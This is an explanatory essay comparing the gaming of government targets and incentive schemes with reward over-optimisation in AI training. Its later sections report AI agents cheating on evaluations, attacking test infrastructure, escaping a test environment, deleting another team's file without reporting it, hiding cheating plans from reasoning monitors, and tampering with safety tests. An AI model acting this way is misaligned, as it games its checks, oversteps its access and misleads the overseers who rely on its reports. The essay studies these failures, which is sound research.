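Economists sometimes look for creative accounting by comparing the yearly growth of a government's debt with its deficit. If debt keeps growing faster than the deficits can explain, officials may be hiding spending. Britain passes this check, with an average discrepancy close to zero over fifteen years. But Hood and Piotrowska found gaming when they studied official documents and more than 100 interviews with people who knew the system. Officials had moved spending into whichever category suited them, which the usual check was not designed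 to detect. For example, they kept some spending off the government's balance sheet.

Institutions also assess their own performance. From 1998, British ministries used Public Service Agreements to promise the Treasury specific results in return for funding. Public Finance's *Brown defends targets as a tool for improvement* (2002) reports that the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, told MPs the government had met 87 per cent of the first targets on time, rising to 93 per cent later. According to a written answer in Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament, the Treasury had assessed 194 targets and counted 169 (87 per cent) as "met or partly met". It then added 11 that had since been "met or nearly met", bringing the total to 180 (93 per cent).

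Michael Howard, the Conservatives' Treasury spokesman, counted differently, claiming that the government had failed or was failing on 40 per cent of the 1998 targets (Hansard, 2003). After a parliamentary committee went through the targets one by one, its chairman, Tony Wright, said that either side could be right, depending on how one treated targets that were "partly met" or "not yet met" (Hansard, 2004). The Home Office reported no failures among its 31 targets (Hansard, 2002). It said it had achieved 19, transferred six to other departments and "rolled forward" the remaining six.

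Wright's committee wanted independent auditors to check the results, but the Treasury refused, arguing that existing scrutiny was adequate (Public Finance, *Treasury rebuffs calls for more scrutiny of Whitehall targets*, 2003).

Many disappointing schemes are never written about. A company that drops a bonus plan after a bad year has little reason to pay for a study of it, and researchers who find no effect often lose interest. In *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014), Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 studies that had gone through one American research programme, including unpublished ones. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies that found nothing, mostly because researchers had not written those up.

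In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found a similar gap in public policy. They obtained all 126 trials that two American teams had run on "nudges", small changes to letters and forms meant to encourage an action. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the action by 1.4 percentage points. In trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points, and selective publication explained about 70 per cent of the difference. Neither study concerns metric regimes, but the same bias could have inflated the small average gains that researchers report for merit pay and performance management.

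Governments that punish bad news can hide a failure for much longer. Historians could not document false reporting under Soviet plan targets in detail until the archives opened. A similar regime whose archives remain closed may still look successful.

### Why failures become famous

Wright's committee tried to be balanced in its findings on targets, published in July 2003. Journalists picked out one paragraph, about the Bristol eye hospital where at least 25 patients had lost their sight because follow-up appointments were delayed. Wright recalled that the reported number of victims grew from tens to hundreds within a day, and to thousands by the time *The Sun* had the story. Evan Harris, a Liberal Democrat MP who opposed targets, replied that even three such patients would be a scandal, and Wright did not disagree. The harm was real and deserved reporting, but anyone who learned about targets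 from that week's news would have had a poor idea of how they usually work.

Readers encourage this kind of selection. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed experiments with tens of thousands of headlines. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 per cent.

Officials with legal powers add to the imbalance because they investigate suspected wrongdoing and can obtain testimony and documents that ordinary researchers can't. This is why the records on Soviet plan targets, Wells Fargo's sales goals, police crime statistics and Atlanta's school tests are so detailed. Lawyers searched millions of Wells Fargo's documents, which they would not have done if its sales goals had worked well.

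Political opponents can even get an improvement treated as a failure. The British government wanted 75 per cent of 11-year-olds to reach the expected standard in mathematics, and the share rose from 62 to 73 per cent. Estelle Morris, the education secretary, had promised to resign if the literacy and numeracy targets were not met. By Wright's account, schools had substantially met the targets, but her opponents held her to the promise and she resigned. The higher scores might partly reflect teaching to the test, but missing the target by two points was no evidence of that.

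Targets that work well attract less notice. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies gives the example of smallpox, where the number of infections is a very good measure of progress towards eliminating the disease. Health workers eliminated it in the 1970s, and people remember this as a triumph of medicine and rarely as the success of a target. Davies thinks Goodhart's law applies mainly when officials target something they only believe is related to their goal, as the Bank of England did when it tried to control prices through the money supply.

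Some successes also become famous, and these are a selected group too. Conway and Howes recommend the Delivery Unit that Tony Blair set up in 2001 as a model for later governments, because ministries met their targets in education, transport, health and home affairs. But the unit covered only 17 agreements in four departments, all of them priorities for the prime minister, according to Civil Service World's *Special delivery*. Its record is therefore a poor guide to how targets work without attention from powerful people.

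### The cobra bounty

The story that people in colonial India bred cobras for a British bounty is probably false. In *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, traced the tale through old newspapers and government files.

In 1872 the government of Madras, in southern India, began paying two annas for every venomous snake. Hunters brought in 74 snakes that March and 425,057 the following March. After paying £15,728 in a year, the government halved the reward in May 1873 and limited it to cobras. A London newspaper then mentioned an allegation that some people were breeding them. The writer doubted this because the countryside had more than enough wild snakes.

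Officials in Bombay came to believe the rumour anyway. In 1877 they decided against a higher reward because they thought it would encourage breeding, though they cited no case of it. Ten years later they asked the Bombay Natural History Society about it. The society's secretary replied that breeding was "highly improbable" and that, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement. He suspected that the rumour came from people who found snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched to claim the reward on any venomous young. In 1891 Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official, added that snakes grew too slowly for breeding to pay.

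Fayrer's opinion is weaker evidence because he favoured killing snakes, though the Friends of Snakes Society considers it especially useful for that reason. He wanted bounties and was answering an objection to them, while the naturalists had no such obvious stake. The society also has a cause of its own, and missing records cannot prove that nobody ever bred a cobra, but it found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. The usual story ends with the government cancelling the bounty and the breeders releasing their snakes, but the Madras government only reduced the reward for cobras, so a breeder could still have sold his stock.

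The German economist Horst Siebert made the cobra story famous in 2001 when he named the "cobra effect" after it. A better example comes from Hanoi, where the French authorities paid for rat tails in 1902. The historian Michael Vann has described how people cut off the tails and let the rats go, or bred more. The incentive in the cobra story is therefore realistic even if the events are not real, much as the cartoon of the giant nail exaggerates a real problem with Soviet quotas. But the cobra story can't be counted as another recorded failure.

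### Muller's case against metric fixation

In *The Tyranny of Metrics*, the historian Muller (2018) blames many failures on "metric fixation", the belief that organisations should replace experienced judgement with standardised measures and reward or punish people accordingly. He thinks this is often counterproductive. Catholic University of America's *Learning Analytics and the Tyranny of Metrics* (2019) quotes a reviewer who called the book a tour of "data-driven disasters" in fields that include schools, medicine, policing and foreign aid. According to strategy+business' *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation*, the project began with Muller's irritation at spending more and more time, as head of a university department, collecting information that nobody read.

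Collected stories of failure show how metrics go wrong, because the same tricks turn up in unrelated fields. Surgeons improve their success rates by refusing difficult cases, and schools improve theirs by drilling pupils for the test. But these stories are a poor guide to how often metrics go wrong. Muller does not oppose all measurement, and the publisher's description of *The Tyranny of Metrics* on Goodreads also mentions examples of beneficial metrics, but nobody has suggested that he chose his examples at random.

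The reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the title of Muller's book was overblown but the book itself was moderate. In the reviewer's reading, Muller regards metrics as a problem only when collecting and analysing them costs more than it is worth. If so, metric fixation is harmful almost by definition, and the question that needs evidence is how many organisations have it.

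The same reviewer complains that Muller overlooks the difference between businesses and governments. A barber can judge his work by his profits, because unhappy customers go elsewhere. An army has no paying customers, so taxpayers need some measure of what they get for their money, even a poor one. This is a fair point, but profit is less of a safeguard inside a large company. Wells Fargo could not tell from its quarterly profits which of its bankers were inventing accounts.

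Orzel, a physicist, wrote *On Metrics* in response to an interview with Muller, not to Muller's book. Orzel agrees that many academic metrics are worthless but distrusts personal judgement without data, because it lets prejudice go unchecked. Academics know about the bias in student evaluations against some groups of teachers because researchers measured it. People seldom tell stories about harm caused by a lack of metrics, because without numbers they may never notice the harm. The Institute for Government's *Covid-hit public services could be further disrupted by government targets* describes one exception, in which pupils in Wales fell behind those in England after the Welsh government abolished school league tables.

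Muller's defence is that he relies on more than anecdotes. Kling's *Metrics meet the Null Hypothesis* quotes a podcast in which Muller said he was struck by how often scholars in a variety of fields had found that pay for performance does not work. Those findings are compatible with the small positive averages in the meta-analyses. If most schemes achieve little and a few achieve a good deal, many studies will report no effect even though the average is above zero. The findings support scepticism about bonuses much more than they support the belief that bonuses usually end in disaster.

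### From stories to rates and averages

Suppose that of 100 metric regimes, 80 help and 20 fail. If people tell the stories of half the failures and one in twenty successes, they tell 10 stories of failure and 4 of success. If they instead tell the stories of half the successes and one in twenty failures, they tell 40 stories of success and 1 of failure.

| | All regimes | Stories when failures attract attention | Stories when successes do |
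|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 80 | 4 | 40 |
| Failed | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Share that failed | 20% | 71% | 2% |

Someone who read about metric regimes only in newspapers could conclude that targets nearly always backfire, while someone who read only ministries' annual reports on the same regimes could conclude that targets hardly ever do. If the true odds of failure to success are 20 to 80, and people are ten times as likely to report a failure as a success, the odds among the reported cases are 200 to 80, or 5 to 2. Dividing the reported odds by ten would recover the true odds, but nobody knows the actual factor for metric regimes.

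Selective reporting does little to weaken the claim that outright failure is possible. One well-documented case that holds up is enough to support it, and the Colombian army's rewards for kills very probably qualify. Showing that failure is common requires a failure rate, which no number of famous cases can supply. Whether the average incentive regime does more harm than good depends on the size of the gains and losses as well as their number.

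If 95 regimes out of 100 each produce a gain of 1 and the other five each produce a loss of 30, the total is 95 − 150 = −55, an average of −0.55 per regime. Most regimes succeed, but the world would be better off with none of the 100. If instead 80 regimes gain 1 and 20 lose 1, the average is +0.6, although four times as many fail. With 95 successes and five failures, the average turns negative once each failure loses more than 19 times what each success gains.

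A low failure rate alone therefore cannot support Hanson's expectation of modest losses. A commenter on Armstrong's post made the related point that more capable agents might increase both the benefits of successes and the damage from failures, which would raise the risk of catastrophe even if failures became no more frequent.

### A complete list of targets

Researchers can avoid selecting on the outcome by choosing cases before anyone knows how they will turn out. A researcher could take every target a government announces on a given day and follow each one to the end, including those it later drops, merges or redefines. Public Service Agreements come close to such a list. The National Audit Office's *Taking the Measure of Government Performance* (2010) gives the number of targets and indicators in each round, including 560 in 1998, 160 in 2000 and 127 in 2002.

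The shrinking list of targets is a reason for caution about the Treasury's figure of 87 per cent. That figure came from 194 targets, far fewer than the auditors' 560, though the two may have counted differently. Matthew Taylor, a Liberal Democrat spokesman, complained that the Treasury would not publish which targets ministries had "passed, failed, dropped or changed", according to Public Finance's *Departments will have to earn their cash*. If ministries quietly drop the targets they are missing, the success rate among the rest will be misleadingly high.

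In the early 2000s, the National Audit Office, which is independent of the government, began to review the data behind the targets. Its auditors assessed whether the process of collecting, analysing and reporting the figures for each indicator was fit for purpose.

| Targets for | Data systems | Fit for purpose | Adequate but weak | Unfit or not yet working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–06 | 204 | 30% | 47% | 23% |
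| 2005–08 | 237 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 2008–11 | 153 | 58% | 33% | 10% |

The data improved, but mostly where departments kept the same systems from one round to the next. New systems tended to repeat the old mistakes. A weak system did not necessarily produce wrong figures. The National Audit Office's *Second Validation Compendium Report* (2006) explains that poor controls had often left departments unaware of how much error there was. The office's *Fourth Validation Compendium Report* (2007) advised departments to put different people in charge of the data and of the results, since anyone responsible for both has a reason to accept flattering numbers.

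Even perfect data would not always have shown whether a ministry had succeeded. For 36 per cent of the indicators in the last round, the auditors found the basis for claiming success unclear or open to dispute. One agreement promised to put more young people "on the path to success". Another used projected global carbon dioxide emissions up to 2050, which the auditors doubted a British department could do much to change. They concluded that changes in the indicators were not enough to judge the government's performance, because ministries rarely measured the effects of their own actions.

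The reviews therefore cover the whole list but leave the net effects unknown. The auditors had been asked about the data, and in 2003 they had no plans to check whether ministries were meeting all their targets, a spokesman said in Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003). More recently, they have assessed the full list of 43 environmental targets and commitments and expect the government to meet only nine, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government falling short on environmental targets*. That is far below 87 per cent, but it does not show how often targets fail to do any good, because a river can miss its target and still be cleaner than it would have been without one, and a ministry can meet a target and achieve nothing. Britain's most senior civil servant once pointed out that the easiest way to meet a target for more farmland birds was to breed them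 in cages and release them.

A fair study would have to draw targets at random from the full list and apply the three tests of outright failure to each. Some selection would remain because ministers choose what to target, and Harris warned that resignations over missed targets would push them towards goals they were sure to reach. They may also set a target just after an unusually bad year, when some improvement was likely anyway. The results would apply only to British ministries, not to armies or banks.

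The sample would also have to be large. If 5 per cent of regimes are disasters, a random sample of 20 has a 36 per cent chance of containing none of them (0.95^20), and a sample of 50 still has an 8 per cent chance. A researcher with a fair sample of 20 could therefore easily find only successes, even if the disasters are bad enough that the average regime does more harm than good.

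## Do the lessons carry over to machine learning? Theory and experiments

Even if we knew exactly how often British ministries' targets failed, that would be weak evidence about AI systems unless targets and training rewards go wrong for the same reasons. Economists and computer scientists have tried to describe those reasons in models that apply to both a teacher paid a bonus and a program trained on a reward function.

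### Several tasks, only some of them measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the best-known of these models in 1991. An agent divides limited time between several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. A larger bonus for a measured task makes the agent work harder, but it also draws time away from the unmeasured ones. The best bonus is therefore smaller than it would be if the measured task were the only one, and sometimes it is zero. In their example, a teacher may do more for pupils when paid a fixed salary than when pay is linked to test scores, because creative problem-solving is hard to test.

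Suppose the benefit to pupils from each activity is the square root of the weekly hours a teacher spends on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before.

| | Test practice | Problem-solving | Benefit that shows in test scores | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 4 hours | 4 hours | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Small bonus | 5 hours | 4 hours | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Large bonus | 10 hours | 0 hours | 3.2 | 3.2 |

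Test scores and the teacher's hours both rise with the bonus. But the small bonus is a partial success and the large one is an outright failure, even though the teacher never cheats.

The fixed salary does well here only because the teacher works eight hours without any bonus. A program that learns entirely from rewards has no such habit, but a language model has something like it. The model learns its behaviour from human writing before reinforcement learning begins, and light reinforcement learning leaves much of that behaviour in place.

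*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the model to a self-driving car. Its designers can easily reward the car for finishing a trip quickly without speeding or crashing, but they have no good measure of whether it helps other drivers keep traffic moving. They may need to deliberately weaken the reward for speed so that a rough reward for cooperation still has some effect.

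### When an incomplete reward does unlimited harm

The worst the teacher can do is stop teaching problem-solving. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when the harm has no such limit. In their model, people value several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and the reward covers only some of them.

One example is a website that recommends content, whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the site begins with little revenue or engagement, and the program gives up diversity and well-being evenly to increase them.

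| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest reward | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers chose well at first. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses only 3 units of the budget, while lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13. Once both reach 5, trading more diversity for revenue is no longer worthwhile, but it still raises the reward. Someone who evaluated the site halfway would have found a clear success.

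In this example the loss stops once diversity and well-being reach zero, because lowering them further would free no more attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under three conditions: lowering a neglected attribute always frees something for the rewarded ones, every sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected attribute can fall very far. Under these conditions, an agent that fully maximises a fixed reward will leave people worse off than they started, whichever attribute the designers omitted.

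Diminishing returns, together with a few technical assumptions, are enough to make extreme changes undesirable. If two attributes always traded one for one, the total would stay the same no matter how far one grew at the other's expense. Diminishing returns are common, so it is more demanding to assume that the agent keeps maximising the same reward without limit. Few institutions do that, because staff get tired or leave and governments revise their targets.

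Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe changes that avoid the harm. If the agent has to leave every unrewarded attribute unchanged, any gain in the reward is a real gain. On the website, however, this rule would keep revenue and engagement at 1, since no attention is left for them. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because the designers would have to protect attributes they never listed.

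Alternatively, people can check on the agent regularly and change its reward or switch it off. They would reward whatever currently adds the most value for the resources it uses, and on the website they would stop at 5 each. This works only if the agent wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't interfere with their control. If the agent may destroy things for no benefit, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once.

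### What principal-agent economics leaves out

Hanson's expectation of modest losses comes from a much larger literature than the multitask model. Carlier and Davidson searched that literature for models that resemble advanced AI and consulted economists who specialise in contracts. They found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent.

Most of the models also assume that the employer knows every action the agent could take but cannot see which one the agent chose. This rules out the accidents that worry many writers on AI. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine asked to make the oceans less acidic invents a catalyst that does so quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Its designers would have forbidden this if they had thought of it. A few economists have modelled employers who are unaware of some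 actions, but the harm then follows almost directly from that assumption, so the models give little idea of how likely the harm is.

Carlier and Davidson thought economics could help estimate agency rents, which are what agents earn beyond the minimum needed to get them to do the job. Rents tend to rise when a task is complex or hard to monitor, and to fall when agents compete. AI could raise rents because people may find its work harder to check, or lower them through intense competition, since copying a program is much easier than training another worker. Even a good estimate of the rents would not show what AI systems might do with the wealth and influence they gained.

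Hanson replied that people can object to any theory because its conclusions depend on its assumptions, and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even though their results follow directly. He is right that sensitivity to assumptions does not refute a theory. But a literature with almost no weak employers offers little evidence about what happens to them, so it neither refutes the optimistic argument nor gives it much support.

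### Norms and courts fill the gaps

Human contracts are incomplete for many of the same reasons that AI reward functions are. Nobody can think of every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a program that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. It circled hitting targets and never finished the race.

They also compare a robot and a person who both earn a reward for each box they carry across a room. When someone puts a vase in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward does not cover vases. The person walks round it, although her contract does not cover them either. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. Courts and shared customs have in effect added a term to her contract.

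Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that any reliable solution for AI will need to draw on norms in a similar way. A fixed list of norms would not be enough, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured people, the vase doesn't matter, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients.

Since 2018, language models have learned a great deal about human customs, and they can now usually explain why one should not break a vase. It is less clear whether this knowledge will guide a model's behaviour when breaking a rule earns a higher reward. People sometimes break norms they know, as teachers in Atlanta did when they corrected their pupils' answers.

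### Partial success and failure on one curve

For both the teacher's bonus and the website's reward, partial success and outright failure are different points on one curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised against a proxy, using the gold model's scores as an independent measure of the results.

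In the simpler of their two methods, best-of-n selection, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger *n* means more optimisation pressure. The researchers expressed the pressure as *d*, the square root of the divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have shifted. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. They found that:

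true reward = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here *a* is how quickly the reward rises at first, *b* is how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down, and the starting model scores 0. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, the reward is 0.9 at *d* = 1 and peaks at 2.5 at *d* = 5. It then falls to 0 at *d* = 10 and −2.4 at *d* = 12. Any result above 0 is a partial success because it is better than the starting model, which had no such selection.

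These coefficients are only an illustration. Reaching *d* = 5 would mean choosing the best of about 200 billion answers, and the researchers stopped at 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. But they did see the gold score rise and then fall. They had chosen the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. A similar formula, with *bd* replaced by *b* ln *d*, fit the reinforcement learning results.

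Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. This fits Hanson's claim that smarter agents are not more troublesome, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. They also warned against extending their results to systems that can manipulate the proxy deliberately. Their experiment leaves out the errors of real people, who sometimes prefer answers that only look right.

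Later researchers also found over-optimisation in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Up to a constant, the best achievable gain grows as the square root of whichever is smaller, the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested the predicted effect of data using proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted curve fitted the results closely.

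The rule implies that the number of comparisons needed rises steeply with the divergence. Ignoring constants, about 22,000 comparisons support a divergence of 10, because the natural logarithm of 22,000 is 10. Doubling the divergence to 20 takes about 485 million comparisons and raises the gain by only 41 per cent. Optimising beyond what the data support risks making the results worse. Aouad and colleagues found each peak from the gold score, which a developer training on real human preferences does not have.

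### A proof of catastrophe and its assumptions

The most pessimistic recent theory concerns agents far more capable than those in these experiments. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. A highly capable agent with a slightly wrong reward may do much worse than one that acts at random. Random action is fairly harmless because serious damage takes skill.

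In one of their examples, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut down when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Both measures improve as the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Designers could forbid these tricks, but they cannot list every other trick in advance.

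The proof gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a safe reward must contain:

information in bits ≥ *D* ÷ *p*

*D* is larger when good outcomes are rarer, and *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Suppose safety requires an average score of 0.5, an agent with an arbitrary goal would score about 0.01, and *p* is one in a million. *D* is then about 2.3, and the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits (about 0.29 megabytes). But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes in case most prove unattainable.

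How worrying the result is therefore depends on quantities nobody has measured. The basic proof also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. An extension lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Neural networks generalise more flexibly, and a language model starts with much information about what people want. The proof is a reason to take the possibility of catastrophe seriously for very capable agents, but it cannot show that real systems meet its conditions.

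Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a little information about people's preferences is enough to find a reward that improves on the starting point, as long as the optimisation pressure is low enough. The theory therefore allows for both modest gains at low pressure and catastrophe at high pressure. Human institutions operate mostly at low pressure, so we would expect their partial successes whether or not more pressure would eventually make outcomes worse.

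### Cheating in tests of recent models

The gap between a reward and its purpose also appears in tests of current systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the computer that ran the test. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the tests, gives rates ranging from 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor could have missed some attempts.

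More capable models did not cheat more often, which again fits Hanson's claim. But five advanced models from two companies are a small sample, and similar rates of cheating do not mean similar harm. On a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

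The AISI tests are also relevant to the vase example. When researchers asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time. In some runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took the action anyway. These runs suggest that a model can recognise a norm without following it, though some of the other cases may have been honest misunderstandings of the rules.

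The startup Gray Swan tested 20 models on more ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

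| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The cheating rates of the two Google models differed by nearly as much as the lowest and highest rates overall, so current training does not inevitably produce frequent cheating. However, results on one test do not reliably predict results on another. OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's in AISI's tests, while a newer OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's.

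These rates measure how often the measured result differs from the real goal, not the net effect of using the metric. About 2 per cent of Wells Fargo's accounts were suspect, but that figure alone could not show whether the sales goals had been worthwhile overall. An agent that cheats in 4 per cent of runs may be well worth using if the user can spot and discard the bad results, but if it deletes files that people need, the benefits of the other runs may not outweigh the loss.

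Attempts to stop cheating can also hide it. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported penalising a model during training when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. When the penalty was strong, the model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning and went on cheating. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Wells Fargo's managers were in a similar position when their staff moved money into false accounts to pass a check for empty ones.

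Cheating may also spread beyond the tasks where it was rewarded. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misaligned behaviour. If this is common, counting only the harm from the original shortcuts will underestimate the harm from a faulty reward.

### How training differs from running an institution

Machine learning can search for loopholes faster than people can, which is a reason to be less optimistic. Wells Fargo's bankers worked out their tricks over years, each trying a few at a time, while Gao and colleagues' system could compare 60,000 answers to a single question. Training can find loopholes that no employee would have the patience to look for, including ones nobody has thought to forbid.

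Developers, however, can choose how much pressure to apply, whereas a minister who sets a target can't control how hard managers will search for ways round it. A developer can stop training early or penalise a model for moving far from its starting behaviour, though in Gao and colleagues' experiments the penalty worked no better than stopping early. Choosing the stopping point still requires some independent measure of the true goal, and a developer under pressure to release a more capable model may be tempted to train past that point.

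Shared norms protect institutions better than they currently protect AI training. Some Atlanta teachers reported the cheating, and some Wells Fargo employees said they had lost their jobs for refusing to take part. People in one organisation differ in their scruples, so a bad incentive rarely corrupts all of them. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so a flaw in one copy is probably present in the others. The shared training also makes repair easier, because a developer can fix every copy by correcting the model.

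Outside checks distinguished the better human regimes from the worse ones, and in some ways AI systems are easier to check. Investigators can keep a full record of an agent's actions, whereas Wells Fargo's lawyers had to conduct many interviews. AISI examines these records by hand before it publishes a model's results, and it knows of no successful cheating that these reviews missed. But it expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve. Some tasks also lack a check like the one provided by English hospital patients, who knew how long they had waited. If an agent does AI safety research, for example, people may struggle to tell whether the research is good.

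Machine learning experiments can be repeated, which clearly favours optimism. Nobody can run Atlanta's schools again without the superintendent's targets, but a developer can train two versions of a model with different rewards and give both the same tasks thousands of times. Repeated runs also help detect rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in every 1,000 runs, a test of 475 runs has a 62 per cent chance of missing it, and a test of 5,000 runs has a less than 1 per cent chance. These figures apply only to situations like those in the test. They would be misleading for a system that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, which is close to what Wentworth feared.

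A developer can also test a system before anyone depends on it and withdraw it if the results are bad. Wells Fargo took 14 years to abolish its sales goals after the first dismissals, and the Soviet Union could hardly have tried its plan on a small scale first. Withdrawal is the machine-learning version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's off switch, and both work only if people notice the problem in time and the system does not prevent them from acting. Developers cannot withdraw open models, because they cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most in Gray Swan's tests.
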